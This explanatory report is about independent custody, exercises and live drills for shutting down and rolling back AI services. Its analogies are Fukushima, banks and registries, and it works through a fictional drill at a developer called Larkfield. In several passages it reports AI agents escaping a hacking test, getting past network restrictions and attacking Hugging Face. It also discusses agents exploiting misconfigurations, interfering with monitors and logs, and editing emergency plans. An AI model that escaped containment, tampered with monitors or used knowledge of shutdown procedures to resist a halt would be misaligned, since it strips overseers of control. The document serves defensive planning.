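Japan built a network of off-site emergency centres after a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999. National officials, local officials and the plant's operator were supposed to meet at the nearest centre and manage the response together. The centre for the Fukushima Daiichi plant was in Okuma, about five kilometres from the reactors.

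On 11 March 2011, the earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications, and the backup generator failed at first. Many of the officials due to go there could not reach it or were dealing with the tsunami. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, although a government ministry had recommended them two years earlier. As radiation rose and supplies ran short, the staff abandoned the centre on 15 March and moved to the prefectural government's offices in Fukushima City, about 60 kilometres from the plant.

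The centre meant to manage an accident at the plant belonged to a different organisation, but it was so close to the plant that one earthquake disabled both, and the accident then made the centre unsafe. An outside custodian whose systems run in the developer's cloud region has the same weakness.

At Fukushima, the plant's own emergency building was more useful than the external facility, which wasn't designed for the actual danger. The operator, TEPCO, had finished the plant's building in July 2010, after a 2007 earthquake damaged another of its plants and made the emergency room there hard to use. The building could withstand strong earthquakes and had its own generator and air filters. Staff directed the work on the reactors from there throughout the crisis.

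### What carries over to AI

The table compares the features that affect whether outside custody helps. The last column describes a large AI service whose developer has not published the weights.

| | Large US banks | Internet registries | US nuclear plants | AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the outside copy is renewed, or the material changes | Filed every two or three years | Deposited daily | Changes reported within 30 days | Material can change weekly or faster |
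| Main reason for secrecy | Commercial and customer information | Personal data | Sabotage; evacuation plans are largely public | Sabotage, theft of weights and evasion by the model |
| Who could take over | The FDIC, then another bank | A standby operator | Nobody at short notice | A cloud provider could stop it; few could keep it running |
| Time to act | Often a weekend | Hours or longer | Minutes to hours | Minutes in an attack; months in a planned wind-down |
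| Outsider's authority | Takes control of the failed bank | Contract and control of the central directory | Can order evacuations and close the plant | Depends on the country; mostly proposed in the United States |

AI systems change too quickly for developers to file plans as rarely as banks do. If a bank files every three years, the copy is on average about 18 months old. An internet registry's daily deposit is on average about half a day old, and a program exports it automatically. An AI developer could also automate daily deposits of the parts of its plan that software can produce, such as the list of places where each model runs and the fingerprint of the known-good version. A person would still need to check any instructions written by people. Developers also have no common format, so each custodian would have to learn each developer's system until a standards body agreed on a format.

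Registries are a weaker comparison when it comes to secrecy, because a leak would expose people's details but would not help anybody resist a takeover. Nuclear power is a better model, since authorities publish the evacuation route that residents need but keep the arrangements for guarding the reactor secret. An AI developer could likewise tell its customers how much warning to expect and which older model will replace the current one, while keeping the commands and credentials to itself. A customer such as a hospital would get most of what it needs from that information, and an attacker would learn little.

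The lack of a capable substitute operator is a more serious difference, at least for keeping a service running. Nominet could run .wed because one registry works much like another. A rival developer could not easily run an unfamiliar model with its own classifiers and tools, and the owner would be reluctant to give a rival the weights. The cloud provider that already runs the model is a better candidate, if it has a tested deposit and money to pay engineers. The problem nearly disappears for models with published weights, since other companies can already host them.

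Stopping a model takes much less knowledge than running one. A cloud provider can cut power or network access without understanding the system prompt. It mainly needs to know which machines to stop and whom to warn, and a current inventory supplies both. The case for giving outsiders material is therefore stronger for shutting a service down than for keeping it running, because a shutdown does not require a complete, working copy of the product.

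A custodian who has to open an envelope and find an expert is of little use in a fast emergency. The nuclear example suggests giving outsiders their own task instead of a copy of the operator's. A cloud provider would have a procedure for isolating the developer's machines, a hospital for working without the model, and a company such as Hugging Face for locking out intruding agents. The developer would have to warn all of them promptly, using an agreed scale. A fifteen-minute deadline is demanding, but nuclear plants can evidently meet it. In the Hugging Face incident, such a deadline would have helped only once OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

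Bank resolution and nuclear regulation rest on decades of law, which AI mostly lacks. ICANN's power over registries comes largely from contracts, which AI companies could use now. A developer's contract with its cloud provider could require the provider to stop specified machines when a named auditor or regulator asks, even if the developer's management objects. The contract would need a penalty for false alarms, a rule for warning safety-critical customers before a shutdown, and a term preventing the developer from cancelling as soon as a dispute began. It would not cover a developer that owns its data centres.

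## Exercises, recovery tests and upkeep

A cloud provider may agree by contract to stop a developer's machines when an auditor asks, but have nobody on the night shift who knows about the agreement. Rehearsals can uncover gaps like this before an emergency. The cheapest kind is the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in a simulated emergency. The AI rehearsals that outsiders know most about are tabletop exercises.

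### Exercises with officials

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held an early AI incident exercise in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to a simulated cyberattack on a system that used AI, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) lists Amazon Web Services and Palantir among the other participants. A CISA official told Axios that the agency learned whom to call at the companies, and they learned whom to call in government. Knowing whom to call is useful but limited, as OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch in July 2026 three days before either realised that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

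CISA tested a draft playbook in a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives both exercises' objectives and the first exercise's scenario, but no results.

RAND Europe ran three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had backed with public money, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second of two rounds added a competing model with equal abilities, few safeguards and published weights.

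The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also struggled with whether to act against FlowGPT's developer, because doing so meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state had promoted as a strategic asset. The government had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks, so they had to rely on the company's own assessment. Once the second model appeared, they could no longer control the problem by putting pressure on the first developer.

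These disputes matter for custody because a government that has invested in a developer has some of the same reasons to delay a shutdown as the developer's managers. Such a government may be a poor choice to hold the plan alone. Sharing custody with an independent auditor would help, as would having the government accept a shutdown threshold in advance. However, the exercises drew on discussions by about 50 people, and they are better evidence of which questions officials find hard than of which answers would work.

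An American series of exercises went further and simulated AI systems outside anyone's control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in a format designed for 10 to 16 players. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

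The players in RAND's exercise wanted different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and faster analysis of AI models. They also wanted a plan, prepared before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They thought the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. RAND designed the exercise to need no preparation, so the players could not try out a plan of their own. Comparing teams with and without a plan would give stronger evidence on whether a plan helps.

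### Exercises by companies

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a catastrophic incident. The main example was a cyberattack that disrupts banking, internet access, electricity or water, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said it did not treat them as inevitable. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of the Axios article, adds that Anthropic declined to comment and that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This planning prepares companies for the political consequences of a disaster, and a company could complete it without learning whether it can stop a model.

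Anthropic also tests its monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company focuses more on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. Such tests cover detection, but staff still have to practise responding to an alert.

In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role play about AI failures. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that judges whether a politically explosive video is fake. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every AI system have a "short-term containment plan" before deployment, because finding the cause of a fault can take weeks. An exercise could rehearse that plan with a second round set ten days after the shutdown, when nobody yet knows the cause and customers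 want the model back.

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* recommends drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST, the national standards institute, may also organise tabletop exercises through a new group of specialists, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

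### What a discussion cannot test

A tabletop exercise works well for testing decisions, contacts and authority. The facilitator can announce that the head of security is on a plane, then ask the deputy whether she may order a shutdown. If the developer and the regulator each expect the other to act first, they will find out within minutes. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, reports that one consultant who runs exercises for energy companies has the chief information officer get stuck in a lift. A security researcher told Hurley that without a clear aim, participants end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Hurley also cites advice to introduce tool failures and to decide beforehand what counts as success, such as a response time.

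Discussing a recovery plan in a tabletop exercise cannot show whether a password works or an old model will load. If GitLab had held such an exercise in January 2017, its engineers would probably have said they would restore the database from the daily export, without knowing the export was failing.

NIST's older guidance likewise separates tabletop exercises from functional exercises, in which staff carry out their emergency duties in a simulated setting, and from tests, which measure whether a system or component works. Its contingency planning guide for federal computer systems, revised in 2010, bases the scale of the exercise on how much harm losing the system would do. A discussion is enough when the harm would be small, but for the most important systems, agencies should hold a full-scale exercise that includes recovery at another site. Under the guide, agencies should also keep a copy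 of the plan at the backup site and with the backup media, and record who has each copy. This advice supports keeping an offline duplicate, but not placing it in independent custody.

Google has run live drills since 2006 in a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT). Engineers deliberately break parts of working systems or simulate the loss of an office or data centre, and the remaining teams have to keep services running. The organisers bar some experts and managers from helping, which reveals knowledge that only one person has. An AI developer could run a rollback drill without help from the engineer who wrote the runbook.

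### Seven tests from cheap to costly

A developer can find many faults before it touches the live service. The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Test | Measure |
|---|---|
| Check the version number and digital fingerprint of every copy | Share of copies that are current and unaltered |
| Have the custodian retrieve its copy without the developer's network | Minutes from the request to a readable plan |
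| Call every contact, sometimes at night | Share who answer within 15 minutes |
| Use break-glass access | Minutes to a working login; share of emergency accounts that work; whether security staff notice the login |
| Restore the known-good version on separate machines | Time until it passes the test questions; share of normal traffic it could carry |
| Halt part of the live service | Minutes from the order until the last copy stops; customers cut off by mistake |
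| Run an unannounced drill with the custodian | Time from alarm to restored service, compared with the recovery time objective; share of steps that fail |

The first test can run automatically after every release. The custodian's retrieval takes a few people less than an hour, and a developer might ask for it every quarter. Under split custody, enough holders to meet the threshold should rebuild the key on an offline computer at least once a year. This briefly puts the whole key in one place, so the developer should issue new shares afterwards.

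Break-glass tests also have to include a real login. An engineer who only checks that the credentials envelope is in the safe will not discover that somebody has disabled the account. Checking that the login triggers an alert is just as important, because otherwise an intruder could use the emergency account unnoticed.

Before halting a live system, the developer needs to know what else will stop. Saul (2026), who leads an Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advises them to draw up a decision tree beforehand, showing which parts they can isolate without breaking the rest and what could happen if they do nothing. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that responders who don't understand the scope of an incident may suspend far too much. Tests should therefore measure how many customers lose service as well as how long the halt takes, because a halt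 completed within five minutes has still gone badly if it disconnects every hospital.

The time to halt counts toward the recovery time objective. If the plan allows two hours for the whole recovery and the halt takes 90 minutes, engineers have half an hour to load and check the older model. A dangerous agent also needs a separate, much shorter limit for the halt, because it can keep doing damage until it is stopped, while the service can safely stay down for longer.

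A few successful drills are weak evidence that a plan is reliable. A custodian with a true failure rate of 22% would still retrieve the plan correctly 12 times in a row about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row. Weekly retrievals would reach that number in a little over a year, but nobody will hold 59 unannounced drills. Live drills are therefore better for finding faults than for estimating how often the plan would fail.

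### A drill at a fictional developer

Larkfield, a fictional developer, sells an AI agent to 300 businesses. Its plan allows 30 minutes for a halt and two hours for the whole recovery. An auditor in another city holds a copy.

On a Tuesday morning, two employees acting as drill controllers tell the engineer on call that this is a drill in which an agent seems to have taken over the staff login system. The responders may not use that system, the company chat or the office telephones. They will stop one of Larkfield's 20 groups of servers, and the controllers have already moved most of its traffic elsewhere. Before the responders load the known-good version, the plan requires them to check it against the fingerprint in the auditor's copy, because a real intruder could have altered Larkfield's own records.

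| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Controllers raise the alarm |
| 09:04 | Engineer opens the printed plan |
| 09:11 | Head of security does not answer, on the controllers' instructions; her deputy orders the halt |
| 09:16 | Engineer logs in with a break-glass account |
| 09:26 | Last copy of the model in the group stops |
| 09:31 | Auditor's duty officer answers the deputy's call and offers to ring back on the number in her file |
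| 10:14 | Duty officer confirms the deputy's identity in another way |
| 10:20 | She reads out the fingerprint, which matches the stored files |
| 10:48 | Known-good version finishes loading |
| 10:55 | Test questions reveal that the plan names the wrong safety classifier |
| 11:07 | Engineers load the right classifier and repeat the questions |
| 11:15 | Group returns to service |

Larkfield halts the group in 26 minutes, inside its limit, but takes two hours and 15 minutes to restore service. Most of the delay comes from the telephone call. The auditor rings back before releasing anything, in case the caller is an impostor. But the number in its file is for Larkfield's switchboard, which is assumed lost in the drill, and finding another way to confirm the deputy's identity takes 43 minutes.

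Neither organisation could have found this fault alone. The auditor can open its copy in a few minutes, and the copy is correct. If a Larkfield employee had played the auditor, the call would have gone smoothly and the company would have finished in about an hour and a half. Larkfield would, however, have found the wrong classifier whenever it restored the old model on its own machines.

Larkfield's remedy, which costs almost nothing, is to give the auditor three personal mobile numbers, agree on a spoken passphrase that both sides keep on paper, and try the call again the next week. Dropping the identity check would save more time but let anyone with a convincing story obtain the plan.

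Two of the plan's 24 steps failed, or about 8%. One failure delayed the process by 43 minutes and the other by 12, so the controllers should record the time lost at each step as well as the failure rate. Even rare failures add up over a long procedure. If each of 24 steps works 98% of the time, the whole sequence runs without a fault only about 62% of the time.

Stopping one group in 20 also leaves a company-wide outage untested, as Facebook's regional drills did before 2021. Larkfield still does not know whether its emergency login would work if every server restarted at once, or whether it has enough machines to run the old model for all 300 customers.

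### Keeping the plan current

Because scheduled reviews cannot keep up with frequent changes, certain events should require an update straight away:

- a new model, classifier, system prompt, tool or serving configuration;
- a new data centre, cloud account or partner with its own copy of the model;
- the departure of anyone the plan names, or a new telephone number;
- a new safety-critical customer, or a change in what an existing one will fall back on;
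- a change of staff, address or identity check at the custodian;
- any use or replacement of an emergency credential;
- a drill, a real incident or a near miss.

Someone has to be responsible for these updates. Brennen lists nine questions that a company's incident policy should answer, including who will revise the procedures over time.

Software can send each approved version to the custodian, who checks the signature and returns a dated receipt with the version's fingerprint. If no receipt arrives within a day, the system should alert the person on call, much as a missed deposit by an internet registry counts as an emergency. Delaying every model release until the custodian replies would give more certainty, but it could hold up an urgent repair while the custodian is on holiday.

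The names in a plan go out of date quickly. If a plan names 12 people and 15% of staff leave or change jobs each year, the chance that all 12 names are still right after six months is about 38%. Naming duties instead of people helps, since a duty roster always has somebody on it. The roster then has to be available offline, with mobile numbers. When anybody with release authority leaves, managers should also tell the custodian that day, because a former employee who knows the passphrase could otherwise ask for the plan.

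Developers should replace an emergency credential after every use, after every drill and whenever one of its holders leaves, then test the new one by logging in before they seal it away. Keeping two emergency accounts makes this safer, because one still works if replacing the other's credential goes wrong. The plan also needs a list of the credentials that software uses, because operators revoke them when they halt an agent. Saul recommends cataloguing these before an incident, including API keys, service accounts and the tokens that let one system act for another. A program can produce this list every day, but somebody should check a few entries by hand.

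Developers must also keep their own AI agents from editing the plan. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also recommend that agents be unable to interfere with monitors and logs, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The same protection makes sense for the emergency plan. Agents can suggest changes in a separate draft. Two people then compare the draft with the old text, and each signs it with a physical security key that no agent can operate. The custodian refuses any version without both signatures. An agent that took over an employee's account could still alter the draft, so the signers have to read every changed line, including telephone numbers and web addresses.

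### The risks of live drills

Drills can cause the accidents they rehearse. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of an emergency power supply. An AI developer practising a halt might close the wrong gateway or find that the older model can't handle the traffic. Controllers can limit the danger by starting with a small group of servers, warning hospitals and other safety-critical customers, and agreeing on a condition for calling off the drill. They also need a phrase that means "this is real", in case an actual incident begins during the drill.

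People outside the company may mistake an unannounced drill for a real emergency. The custodian's duty officer might call the police or a regulator, so at least one senior person at the custodian should know about the drill in advance. Attackers could also pretend that their break-in is a drill, so responders need a way to check with a drill controller by telephone, not through the company chat.

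Drills carry some risks particular to AI. A drill produces logs of which accounts stop the model and in what order, and developers should keep those logs out of training data. Using a capable AI system to play the attacker can make a drill more realistic, but the system could also escape, as OpenAI's agents did from a hacking test. NIST, NSA and CISA accept using AI this way only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems.

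A partial drill often makes financial sense. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a day, and a drill costs $23,000 in staff time and reserved machines. A 1% chance that the drill causes a two-hour outage would add about $8,000 in expected lost revenue. A hidden fault that lengthened a real outage by five hours would cost about $2.1 million. The drill would pay for itself if it had at least a 1.5% chance of removing a fault that would otherwise cause such a delay before the next drill. These figures are illustrative and leave out harm to customers and others, which could strengthen or weaken the case for a drill.

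Stopping an entire public service without warning is much harder to justify, because the drill would certainly cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Research clusters, where OpenAI's incidents of 2026 began, are a better place to test a complete halt. A developer could start a harmless training job that deliberately breaks the internet rules, then see whether it stops automatically and, if it doesn't, how long staff take to stop it by hand. If OpenAI had run such a job in early September, it might have learned, before an agent got past the restrictions on 20 September, that its automatic stop did not work. The October practices include a similar check before a restart. Engineers replay the original incident to confirm that the new controls would catch it.
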